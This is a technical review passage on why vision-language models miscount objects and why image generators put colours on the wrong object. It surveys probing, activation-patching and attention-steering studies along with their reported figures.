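Number-selective units are better suited to estimating than to counting. With the tuning in the formula above, going from one dot to two moves a full unit along the logarithmic scale, but going from 16 to 17 moves only 0.09. Combining many noisy units can give a finer estimate than using one, but in tests by Cho and colleagues the combined estimate was still usually inexact. After training, a decoder reading all the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer was off by 1.27 dots on average and gave the exact total 29.2% of the time. The best of the twelve architectures reached 34.9%.

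Zhang and Wu's number-trained network remained accurate for one, two and four dots when the dot sizes became more varied, but made errors on larger numbers. Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, found a similar division between small and large numbers in a network trained to tell from two images whether someone had put an object into a scene, taken one out or shaken the scene. Although it trained on at most three objects, its internal vectors for images of up to thirty objects lay along a line, roughly in order of number. Images with zero to six objects formed a separate cluster for each number, while those with more objects were not clearly separated. No label stated a number, but "put" always meant one more object and "take" one fewer, so this network had more guidance about number than one trained to name objects.

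Nasr and colleagues point out that true counting is sequential and depends on knowing that each number is one more than the last. Their network processes the whole image in a single pass and has no step that marks an item as counted. A signal for the total number of items would also not be enough to answer "How many red cups are there?" on a table with blue ones, because the model would first have to exclude the blue cups.

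## Counting in vision-language models: where the number goes wrong

If a picture shows seven red cups and a model answers "six", the error could come from any of three steps. The model may have overlooked a cup or merged two into one. It may have separated all seven but miscounted them. Or it may have reached the right total and then produced the wrong number word. Researchers have tried to tell these errors apart, mostly in open models and with simple drawn shapes.

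### How far current models can count

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on images of black dots on white and on two collections of photographs, asking for a single number as the answer. The table covers seven of the models, and its second column gives the largest number of dots up to which a model's smoothed accuracy curve stays at 80% or higher.

| Model | Reliable range for dots | Photographs of 2–10 objects | Photographs of 8–80 objects |
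|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 65.6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62.2% | 11% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74.4% | 22% |

The ranges are rough. The 95% interval runs from 6 to 50 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 3 to 20 for Grok 4.20.

Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the right count for all 50 test images of up to 60 dots, so it can evidently add up and name numbers of that size. Its errors on photographs of 8 to 80 objects therefore probably come mostly from the first step, finding and separating the objects.

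To examine this step, Jia and colleagues let the models draw numbered tags on the image before answering. For every 100 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash left 14.5 untagged, placed only 1.3 duplicate tags, and placed 12.6 tags where there was no object. A tag too far from its object counts both as a miss and as a tag on nothing, so inaccurate placement may explain some of the apparent omissions. Tagging helped four of the nine models on the photographs with few objects, but the gain was statistically clear for only one.

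Mirrors and windows add a binding problem, because the model has to recognise that two appearances belong to one object. In *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a group of about seven questions on each kind of object in 546 such photographs. One question might ask how many cats are visible, counting reflections, and another how many cats there really are. People answered every question in a group correctly 96% of the time, compared with 13% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3% for GPT-6 Astra. Even when asked only to count everything visible, the two models were off by about three on average, compared with 0.04 for people. The average answer to these questions was 10.9.

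### From the image tokens to the last token

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced the count through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gave the right number for 76% of their images of one to ten dots. They made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They then patched the activations of some tokens from one image into the model's run on the other and recorded how often the answer changed to the first image's number.

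Before layer 15, pasting all the image tokens had a strong and steady effect. From layer 15 on, that effect dropped sharply, while the effect of pasting the last token before the answer rose to a peak at layer 23. Pasting the question's words had almost no effect at any layer. The number therefore seems to go straight from the image to the last token. In Qwen3-VL-4B, an object's identity takes the same route, but spatial relations pass through the question's words.

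With the logit lens, the correct number appeared among the last token's ten highest-scoring words between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first by layers 27 and 28.

These results show when the information moves, but not where the model adds up the dots. Pasting all the image tokens in an early layer transfers the whole picture, so the answer would change even if those tokens held only the separate dots and no total. According to Che and colleagues, an earlier study, *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025), found that count information accumulates from token to token and layer to layer. If so, part of the adding happens before the information moves.

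The researchers then patched one attention head at a time and found that 43 of the model's 784 heads clearly affected the answer. To interpret a head, they took its output alone, passed it through a learned map into the format of the final layer, and looked at which words scored highest. They describe four types:

| Heads | Main layers | What they attend to and produce |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1 | Attend to the objects; output resembles words for colours and shapes |
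| Cross-modal routing | 18–24 | Attend to the objects; output resembles number words |
| Counting aggregation | Late layers | Attend little to the image; output resembles the final answer |
| Awareness | 23 and 26 | One head signals that any object is present, the other how hard the count is |

The routing heads are the likeliest place for a sum to reach the last token, but attention is poorly suited to adding. Its weights always total one, so the average of seven identical dot vectors is the same as the average of three. A head could get around this if it also attended to some fixed token. Suppose that token has four times the weight of a single dot. With *n* dots, the dots' share of the attention is

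*n* / (*n* + 4)

The gap between one dot (20%) and two (33%) is 13 percentage points, but the gap between nine (69%) and ten (71%) is only 2. Such a signal would be precise for small numbers and vague for large ones. Che and colleagues didn't test for this signal, but they found a similar pattern when they projected the model's internal vectors onto a plane. Images with zero to four dots formed separate clusters, while those with more dots increasingly overlapped.

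They also used their findings to fine-tune the model on 8,000 images of dots and polygons, adding a penalty when attention in selected layers strayed from the objects and sharpening the attention of the important heads. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.8% on generated images of realistic objects and from 58.8% to 64.2% on the photographs of PixMo-Count, which Jia and colleagues also used for their images of 2 to 10 objects. Ordinary fine-tuning alone reached 79.8% and 61.7%, so more than half of each gain did not depend on the findings about the mechanism. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full method raised accuracy on PixMo-Count by less than one point.

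### Stones on a Go board

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, built a test in which they could check the first step exactly. They trained a small model from scratch to count the black stones on a Go board, among a varying number of white ones. Each stone was the size of one patch. A linear probe read every token *z*ᵢ from the encoder and output 1 for a black stone and 0 otherwise. The researchers added up the results:

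*N*(probe) = Σ *f*(*z*ᵢ)

The model had learned to count characters in text up to 99, but its training images had at most 49 black stones. It counted up to 49 stones perfectly and got every larger number wrong. The probe, also trained on at most 49 stones, remained correct up to 120. The encoder had therefore represented the stones separately even when the model's answer was wrong.

Within the trained range, the researchers also masked the tokens of one to five stones. The answer fell by exactly the number masked, so the model bases its count on these tokens.

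When a picture contained more than 49 stones, the model mostly answered 49, gave a small number such as 5 or 6, or wrote nothing. Yet when judging whether the number of stones in a picture matched the number of characters in a string of text, it was right more than 70% of the time over much of the range from 50 to 99, compared with 50% for guessing. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the quantity and fails only at the last step, turning that quantity into a number word.

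That goes further than the evidence. A rough estimate could be enough to beat 50%. The model had also never seen a picture whose answer was above 49, so it may have learned not to give such answers. The researchers added up the probe's outputs themselves, so the probe shows that the model represents the stones separately, but not that it has formed a total.

The same limit applies to their test of Qwen3-VL-32B, which used smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. The model's accuracy dropped after five stones and was close to zero by 15, which roughly matches its reliable range of seven dots. The probe's count was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and the stones remained more than 99% decodable through the first 40 layers of the language model. This rules out poor separation of the stones as the main cause, but the model could still fail either at adding them up or at naming the total.

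### The right count behind a wrong answer

A probe on the last token is more informative, because it can use the record of separate objects in the image tokens only if the model has already gathered that information there. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained such probes on InternVL2-1B, InternVL2-4B, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using drawings of one to nine objects. Most types of probe recovered the true count with an F1 score above 80%, but InternVL2-1B itself gave the right answer for only 24% to 30% of the images. The true count also became readable in earlier layers than the model's own answer did.

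Che and colleagues raise the general objection that a linear probe can be over 99% accurate on simple synthetic images before the model has processed them at all. Every object in these drawings had a fixed size, so the coloured area alone is a good guide to the number of objects. The last token might encode area, which a trained probe can convert into a count even though the model has never learned to.

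The result on the drawings was also the opposite of that in the 2024 counting tests, where varied objects were easier to count. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 91% on objects of one colour and shape, and 79% when both varied.

The researchers trained two probes on the same vectors, one to predict the true count and the other to predict the model's answer. They measured how much the directions used by the two probes overlapped, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap was limited for linear probes and close to 0 for non-linear ones. The non-linear result is weak evidence of a mismatch, because two non-linear probes can learn the same task with quite different weights.

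Steering provides a more direct test. Let *w*(true) and *w*(answer) be the probe's weights for the correct number and for the one the model gave. The researchers changed the last token's vector *x* in InternVL2-1B to

*x*′ = *x* + *α* (‖*x*‖/√*D*) *u*

where *D* is the number of entries in *x*, *α* is the strength, and *u* is the difference *w*(true) − *w*(answer), scaled to length one. On the images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at the best strength. On two of the other three sets it rose by 6 to 8 points. Random directions never helped much, and did more harm the stronger they were.

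The direction therefore influences the number the model gives. But the researchers needed the true answer to choose the direction, so the gain doesn't show that the model had worked out the answer itself. Steering towards a chosen wrong number would show whether the direction simply sets the output. The edits were also large. The researchers tried strengths from 5 to 65, and for a vector of 900 entries, about the size in this model, a strength of 30 adds a vector as long as the original.

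One method uses a probe trained to detect errors, so it doesn't need the true count at test time. When the probe predicted a mistake, the researchers told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average. The largest gain was 15.6 points, in InternVL2-4B, but asking again about every image worked just as well there. In InternVL2-1B, where asking again about every image often failed to help, the detector clearly helped. Some of the gain may come from elimination, since telling the model its answer is wrong leaves one fewer number to choose from.

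### Does the encoder carry the count?

In all three studies, the encoder supplied enough information to count simple shapes, but each study measured something different. Pang and colleagues found separate stones in the encoder's output, Che and colleagues found that the image tokens determine the answer, and El-Shangiti and colleagues found a readable total at the last token. None shows that the encoder computes an exact total. The number signals in networks trained only to name objects are also mostly approximate. An encoder can supply enough information by marking every object in its own patch, but the language model still has to add up the marks.

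For small numbers of drawn shapes, then, the loss seems to occur in the language model. This is less certain for photographs, because objects overlap, vary in size and may share a patch. None of the three studies probed an encoder on crowded photographs, but the gap between dots and photographs in Gemini 3.7 Flash suggests that objects in them often aren't separated. Counting also depends on the encoder keeping its patches in order, since mirroring its position code lowered accuracy even though every object was still in the picture.

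### More attention to the objects

If the encoder represents objects that the language model then fails to count, increasing the language model's attention to those objects might improve its counts. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* tests this on Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B, using synthetic images with textured backgrounds and photographs from FSC-147, the source of the 8-to-80-object photographs in the first table. The researchers multiplied the attention weights of chosen tokens, then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. In some versions, they used outlines from a segmentation model to double the weights of object tokens and halve those of background tokens. The table gives the share of counts that were exactly correct.

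| Change to attention | Qwen, synthetic | Kimi, synthetic | Qwen, photographs | Kimi, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Whole image doubled, all layers | 7% | 16% | 23% | 20% |
| Objects doubled, background halved, early layers | 36% | 29% | 20% | 18% |
| Objects doubled, background halved, middle layers | 10% | 24% | 12% | 16% |
| Objects doubled, background halved, late layers | 35% | 30% | 26% | 14% |

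The paper calls late-layer changes guided by outlines the most consistent, but they raised Qwen's accuracy by only 2 to 4 points and lowered Kimi's by about 2. None of the 18 changes improved Kimi's accuracy on synthetic images. With so many attempts, a few small gains would be likely by chance.

The losses in accuracy are more informative. Increasing attention to the right objects in Qwen's middle layers cut accuracy on synthetic images by more than two thirds. This would make sense if the model bases its count on the objects' share of the attention. In the example with the fixed token, doubling the weight of three dots raises their share from 43% to 60%, the normal share for six. The model's answers should then be too high, but the published accuracy figures don't show whether wrong answers were too high or too low.

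Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem either. A reasoning version of Qwen often got stuck in endless loops on images with more than ten objects, and Kimi's reasoning version made larger errors than the ordinary one.

### When the model already knows the number

Models can also miscount even a few parts when the object is familiar. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered well-known things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five commercial models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly but averaged 17% on the altered ones. The average falls to about 11% without the optical illusions, which had yes/no questions and a score of about 51%. On animal legs, the models scored 2%. Three quarters of all answers matched the answer the researchers had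 predicted from prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern.

Some of these images are difficult even for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% when their time was limited. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 554 pairs of images with clearly visible changes, mostly to small numbers, and people chose the right answer for 97.5% of the altered ones. In the main test, sixteen models answering without extended reasoning averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Of all the wrong answers on altered images, 77% were the usual number.

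Larger numbers were also harder to count. Accuracy on the altered images fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones. The models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases where the researchers had removed something, such as one of four legs, and in 22% to 36% of cases where the researchers had added something.

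The picture seems to trigger the usual answer more than the question does. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but when Vo and colleagues removed or replaced the background, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. They report that linear probes on vision encoders counted legs with 95% accuracy, and suggest that the language model then overrides this count. Those encoders must belong to other models, because the five models they tested are closed. The probes might have picked up other traces that the image generator left when it added a leg.

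Alzahrani and colleagues looked for the failure in the last token's attention. The tokens covering the altered parts received 35% more attention in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 20% more in Gemma-3-4B, when the answer was right than when it was wrong. The researchers then doubled or tripled the attention to these parts in selected heads, which raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. However, they used hand-drawn boxes to find the parts and kept the best of 12 settings for each model.

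Other measures had similar effects. Blurring everything except the counted parts and warning that the image might be altered each added 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8. The researchers conclude that the models have the evidence but underuse it. That may be true of the errors these measures corrected, but no single measure closed more than about a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and altered images.

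## Colours on the wrong object: attribute leakage in image generators

Image generators face the binding problem when producing images rather than interpreting them. Given the prompt "a red apple and a green pear", a generator has to put each colour on the right fruit. It can fail by making part of the pear red, swapping the colours or leaving out one fruit. Attribute leakage means that a colour or other attribute appears on an object other than the one it describes. Feng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator, gets such prompts right. Both objects appeared in 34.5% of its images, and both had the right colours in 19.2%.

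### How the words reach the picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, a small grid of vectors called the latent, which a separate decoder can turn into pixels. In training, the system adds random noise *ε* to the latent of a real image, and a network learns to predict that noise. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, give the training loss as the average of

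‖*ε* − *ε*′(*z*, *t*, *c*)‖²

where *ε*′ is the predicted noise, *z* is the noisy latent, *t* is the step and *c* contains the vectors for the words of the caption. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of about 50 steps.

The words enter through cross-attention, which works like the attention in a language model except that the queries come from the image and the keys and values from the prompt. For image location *i* and word *j*, the attention weight is

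*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₗ/√*d*)

where *d* is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over every word *l* in the prompt. The location then receives

*o*ᵢ = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

A word's attention map consists of its weights at all locations. Ideally, the maps for "green" and "pear" both cover the place where the pear is forming. Feng and colleagues build on a finding by Amir Hertz and colleagues that the maps control the image's layout and the values supply its content.

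Red can therefore reach the pear through attention to the word "red" or through other words whose values contain some red. Let *r*ⱼ be the amount of red in the value of word *j*. The pear's location receives Σ *a*ⱼ*r*ⱼ. Suppose the attention weights *a*ⱼ there are 0.5 for "pear", 0.4 for "green" and 0.1 for "red". If only the word "red" contains any red, with *r* = 1, the location receives 0.1. If "pear" has absorbed 0.3 and "green" 0.2 from "red", it receives 0.33. Moving the misplaced weight from "red" to "pear" would still leave 0.26, so correcting the attention maps alone can't remove all the leakage in this example.

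### Mixed vectors from the text encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets its word vectors from CLIP's text encoder, where each vector can draw only on its own word and the ones before it. In "a red apple and a green pear", the vector for "pear" can therefore carry information about "red", but the vector for "apple" can't carry information about "green". An end-of-text token follows the last word. The generator expects 77 vectors, so the system fills the remaining 68 places with copies of that token, called padding. The end token and all the padding can draw on the whole prompt.

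Feng and colleagues tested whether a word's vector also carries content from other words in the prompt. They encoded "a red apple" by itself and as part of "a green bag and a red apple". The short prompt produced a red apple. When they gave each of its words the vector from the long prompt and started from the same noise, the image contained a large area of solid green. This is a single example, and the words also came later in the long prompt, which changes their vectors too. A control prompt such as "a large bag and a red apple" would separate the two effects. Feng and colleagues also report that "a yellow apple and red bananas" tends to produce yellow bananas, which fits left-to-right absorption, although bananas are usually yellow anyway.

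The end and padding vectors seem to matter more for colour than the noun's own vector. Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, encoded phrases such as "blue apple" with and without the colour word, and combined the two sets of vectors in four ways:

| Noun's vector | End and padding vectors | Result for unusual colours |
|---|---|---|
| With colour | With colour | Colour appears, often in a less realistic image |
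| Without colour | With colour | Colour appears, often in a less realistic image |
| With colour | Without colour | Realistic image, colour missing |
| Without colour | Without colour | Realistic image, colour missing |

In the third case, the vector for "blue" was still in the prompt, yet the apple wasn't blue. The pattern is clear, although the researchers judged these results from example images and reported no success rates.

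In a prompt with a bird and a car, the attention maps of the two nouns did not overlap, but those of the padding vectors mixed the two objects. In "a red apple and a green pear", the end token and padding together supply 69 vectors that may contain both colours and both fruits without clearly encoding which colour belongs to which fruit. CLIP's training compares only the first end vector with images, and CLIP's bag-of-words behaviour means that this vector doesn't need to keep the pairs separate.

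If mixed vectors cause leakage, encoding "a red apple" and "a green pear" separately should reduce it. Feng and colleagues did this while keeping the attention maps *M* from the full prompt. They averaged the output over the full prompt's values *V*₀ and those of the *k* separate phrases:

*O* = (*MV*₀ + *MV*₁ + … + *MV*ₖ) / (*k* + 1)

The share of images with both objects in the right colours rose from 19.2% to 22.7%. Part of that gain came from fewer missing objects. Among images that showed both objects, the share with correct colours rose only from about 56% to 60%.

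This is a weak test of the encoder explanation, because the average still includes the mixed values from the full prompt, and every set of values keeps the full prompt's padding. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues generated images from only the padding vector nearest the words, and the images kept the overall layout and meaning. Separating the phrases but keeping the padding vectors leaves much of the mixed content in place.

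Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, looked at the end vectors more closely. They replaced objects in existing pictures, for example turning one pepper into a red diamond and another into a golden apple. An earlier fix takes the end vectors from a prompt without attributes, here "a diamond and an apple". These vectors don't contain the colours, but they still mix the objects. Even when Mun and colleagues also encoded each phrase separately and restricted it to its own region, the apple acquired diamond-like decoration.

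Removing the content of the end vectors altogether did not work either. Replacing them with zeros or with the end vectors of an empty prompt sharply reduced image quality and editing accuracy, so the generator evidently relies on the end vectors.

Their own repair gives every object its own end vectors. For the apple and the pear, it would encode each phrase separately, padding included, and use a mask *m* to confine each set of values to the right region:

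*O* = (*M* ⊙ *m*₁)*V*₁ + (*M* ⊙ *m*₂)*V*₂ + (*M* ⊙ *m*₀)*V*₀

Here ⊙ multiplies the attention weights by the mask, and *m*₀ covers the background. Mun and colleagues report much less leakage, and say the separate vectors and the masks have to work together. The masks come from the objects already in the source picture. A generator that starts from noise has no such objects, so it would first need positions for the apple and the pear.

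### Attention in the wrong place

Attention maps can go wrong even if the word vectors are clean. At each location, the weights add up to one across the words, but every location may give little weight to "pear", in which case the pear doesn't appear. The map for "green" may also spread over the apple, or the maps for "apple" and "pear" may cover the same place. In one of Feng and colleagues' images, a bear had a beak-like mouth, and the map for "bird" was also active over the mouth.

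Feng and colleagues argue that misplaced attention isn't the main cause of colour leakage. In their example, they prompted for a yellow kitchen with black and white floor tiles. Under their method, the attention map for "yellow" still covered part of the floor, but the tiles had no yellow in them. One image isn't enough to establish how often this happens, so repairs that change the maps are a better test of their claim.

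Attend-and-Excite deals with missing objects. At each of the first 25 steps, Chefer and colleagues smooth the map *A*ₛ of every noun *s*, find its highest weight and calculate

*L* = max over *s* of (1 − max *A*ₛ)

If the highest weight is 0.7 for "apple" and 0.2 for "pear", the loss is 0.8 and comes from "pear". The method then changes the latent in the direction that reduces the loss:

*z*′ = *z* − *α*∇*L*

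where *α* is the step size. At three points in the process it repeats this update until every noun reaches a minimum weight, which rises from 0.05 to 0.8.

The loss contains no term for colours, yet Chefer and colleagues found that colours also improved. Their explanation is that the text encoder mixes "green" into its representation of "pear", so strengthening "pear" also strengthens "green". The mixing that causes leakage can therefore help bind colours correctly. But the encoder also mixes "red" into "pear", and this repair does not separate the two colours.

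Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, added the missing constraint. A parser finds that "red" modifies "apple" and "green" modifies "pear". For each linked modifier *m* and noun *n*, the loss is

dist(*m*, *n*) − average over *u* of ½[dist(*m*, *u*) + dist(*n*, *u*)]

where *u* stands for the unrelated words. Minimising the loss brings the maps of linked words together and pushes those of unrelated words apart. The distance between two maps *A* and *B*, each scaled to sum to one, is

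½Σ *A* log(*A*/*B*) + ½Σ *B* log(*B*/*A*)

Suppose the image has just two regions, one for each fruit. If "pear" has 10% of its map on the apple's region and 90% on the pear's, while "green" is split evenly, the distance between the two maps is 0.44. If the split for "green" changes to 20% on the apple's region and 80% on the pear's, the distance falls to 0.04.

The researchers compared the methods on 177 simple prompts, most of which named an animal and a coloured object. People judged whether each attribute appeared on the right object, whether it appeared anywhere it shouldn't, and whether any objects were missing.

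| Method | Attribute on right object | Attribute in a wrong place | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59.1% | 68.6% | 20.6% |
| Phrases encoded separately | 55.7% | 67.6% | 21.1% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 81.9% | 63.8% | 1.4% |
| Linked maps aligned | 94.8% | 23.8% | 2.8% |

An attribute can count in both of the first two columns, for example if both fruits are green. With Attend-and-Excite, the columns add up to 146%, so at least 46% of the attributes appeared on both the right and the wrong object. The method restored nearly all the missing objects and raised correct binding, but it hardly reduced leakage. Aligning the maps cut leakage by about two thirds without changing the text vectors, so attention must play a large part in these errors, contrary to what Feng and colleagues concluded from the kitchen image.

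The loss has one part that separates unrelated words and another that joins linked words, and both seem necessary. In a comparison on 100 harder prompts, raters preferred the full loss for 27, the separating part alone for 3 and the joining part alone for none. Most prompts had no clear winner. More objects went missing without the separating part, and objects were less distinct without the joining part.

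Some errors remain after the maps are aligned. On more natural captions, attributes still appeared in the wrong places in 14.4% of cases, and 34.4% of objects were missing, only slightly below the 36.6% for unmodified Stable Diffusion. Performance also declined as prompts named more attributes, and the method depends on the parser linking the right words. The remaining leakage is consistent with text vectors carrying mixed content, but imperfectly aligned maps could also explain it.

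Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, use a mask to enforce the alignment. A first run finds where "pear" receives attention, and a second run lets "green" act only there. The first run needs just 10% of the usual steps to reach over 99% of the method's final accuracy, so the early steps show where the objects will be. The researchers report that the mask improved binding. They also applied it to DeepFloyd IF, a generator with the larger T5 text encoder.

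Changing only the text vectors can improve colours too. Zhuang and colleagues adjust each noun's vector. For "pear", they calculate how adding "green" changes the vector and how adding "red" changes it:

*v*(green) = pear in "green pear" − pear alone

*v*(red) = pear in "red pear" − pear alone

They then use

pear′ = pear + *αv*(green) − *βv*(red)

where *α* and *β* set the strengths. In practice, they average the differences over five similar objects. On prompts with two coloured objects, the share of generated objects with the right attribute rose from 59.1% to 74.0%, compared with 66.2% for Attend-and-Excite. But only 68.6% of the requested objects appeared, compared with 84.6% for Attend-and-Excite. This repair doesn't touch the padding, so it works against the mixed content there without removing it.

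Together, these results suggest that the text encoder and cross-attention both contribute to leakage in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They don't show how much each contributes, because changing a noun's vector also changes its key and therefore its attention map.

### Text and image in one stream

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the older network with a multimodal diffusion transformer. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes its attention with a single set of keys and values, formed by joining those of the text tokens and image tokens:

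*K* = [*K*(text); *K*(image)], *V* = [*V*(text); *V*(image)]

Every text or image token can attend to all the others. A standard Stable Diffusion 3 setup has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025). The attention between text and image tokens still plays much the same role as cross-attention did in older models.

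The text encoders have also changed. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5-XXL, while FLUX.1 takes its word vectors from T5-XXL alone. T5 lets every word draw on the whole prompt, so the vector for "apple" can now also include information from "green". Because the text tokens also attend to the image, their vectors change as the picture forms.

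Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, used this exchange to study missing objects in FLUX.1-Dev. They trained linear probes on the keys of an object's word to predict whether the object would appear in the final image. Accuracy was close to chance in early layers, where little image information has reached the text, but rose to 91.0% in the best head of the middle layers. During generation, the probes' output first indicated that the object was absent, then shifted towards present as the object took shape.

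To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers subtracted the average key for objects that appeared from the average for objects that didn't, and added the difference to the words' keys. Strengthening the absence signal made more objects appear. FLUX.1's score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on prompts with two objects and from 0.18 to 0.40 on prompts with six. The older generators' limit of about five items applied to copies of one object, but generators evidently leave out different objects too.

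Attribute binding improved less evenly. On one benchmark, FLUX.1's score rose from 0.50 to 0.58 for shape and from 0.64 to 0.70 for texture, but only from 0.79 to 0.80 for colour. Stable Diffusion 3.5 also gained only 0.01 for colour. As with Attend-and-Excite, making sure that a pear appears doesn't ensure that only the pear is green.

### What the padding carries in FLUX.2

FLUX.2 can also take a reference picture, whose tokens join the same stream. The prompt might be "draw a chair in this color", where only the picture shows the colour. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (Ge, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) traced how properties like colour reach the new image in the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 Klein.

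The first experiment took the text tokens' vectors from partway through an editing run and put them into a run with an empty prompt and no reference, so any trace of the reference in the new image must have come from those vectors. The second stopped either the text tokens or the new image's tokens from attending to the reference. The third copied text vectors from one editing run into another with the same instruction but a different reference. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the images.

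| Test | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in an image made from the text vectors | 100% | 91.8% | 0% |
| Lost when text can't attend to the reference | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| Lost when the new image can't attend to the reference | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Transferred with all text vectors | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Transferred with padding vectors only | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0% |
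| Transferred with instruction words only | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

Colour and style thus pass mainly from the reference into the text's padding and from there into the new image, while a person's exact appearance passes directly from the reference's image tokens to those of the new image. The separation is incomplete, because the model also lost the person's identity in almost half the cases when the text's access to the reference was blocked. Ge and colleagues call this effect small, but it is hard to tell how much the block contributed without knowing how often the unmodified model loses identity.

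In a further test on colour and style, the researchers blocked the new image from attending to the reference in the early layers, then cut off the reference entirely once the text tokens had absorbed its content. The colour and style still appeared in their examples, so the text tokens alone can carry these properties.

As in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the padding vectors carry colour, but here the colour comes from a reference image. Each colour reference showed one solid colour, and the prompt asked for one object in that colour, so no second object could receive it by mistake. Testing a reference image of a red apple and a green pear would show whether the padding vectors also record which colour belongs to which fruit.

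### Placing objects in a requested relation

To draw "a red apple to the left of a green pear", a generator has to bind each fruit to a place as well as a colour. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in one of eight spatial relations. These models use separate cross-attention, which makes the route from text to image easier to follow than in models that process both in a joint stream.

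One version replaced the pretrained text encoder with a fixed random vector for each word plus a code for the word's position in the prompt, so no word's vector contained information about the other words. This version put the right colours on the right shapes in 85.5% of its images and also got the relation right in 84.3%. Without the position code, these figures fell to 41.5% and 20.7%, because the model could not distinguish "red square above blue circle" from the same words in another order. Binding therefore does not require word vectors that contain information about neighbouring words, provided the model can use word order.

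In the version with the position code, the researchers found two main steps. A relation head in layer 2 compares the position code of each image location *p* with the vector for the relation word:

score(*p*) = (*W*(query)*e*(*p*))·(*W*(key)*r*)

Here *e*(*p*) is the location's position code, *r* is the relation word's vector, and the two matrices *W* are the head's learned weights. For "left", the score rises steadily towards the left of the canvas. This pattern is present at the first step, before any shapes are visible. The head writes a tag into the image tokens where the first object should go. An object head in layer 4 then matches the tag to the right shape word and brings in the shape. The model uses location to connect an object with its features, as Qwen2-VL does when it retrieves them.

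Switching off the relation head's attention to relation words reduced accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%, and switching off the object head's attention to shape words reduced accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%. To test whether the steps are connected, Wang and colleagues added the relation head's output directly to the position codes. The object head then attended from the tagged locations to the word "square", which it did not clearly do without the tag.

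The version with T5 worked differently. Masking the relation word had little effect, but masking the second shape word lowered accuracy on shapes, binding and relations by 50%. In the fruit prompt, "pear" would likewise contain both the fruit and the instruction to put the apple on its left. When the researchers subtracted the vector for one relation from the second shape word and added three times the vector for another, the objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours.

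Combining so much information in one vector makes the model fragile. Inserting "the" before the second object cut the T5 version's accuracy on relations from 80.8% to 49.8%, while the version with random vectors stayed at about 85%. The extra word also shifted the first object to the left of its correct position relative to the second, by an average of about 34 pixels in images 128 pixels wide. It changed the second shape word's vector, which the model apparently processed as a change in the requested relation. The extra word did not harm colour binding, which rose from 82.0% to 89.4%.

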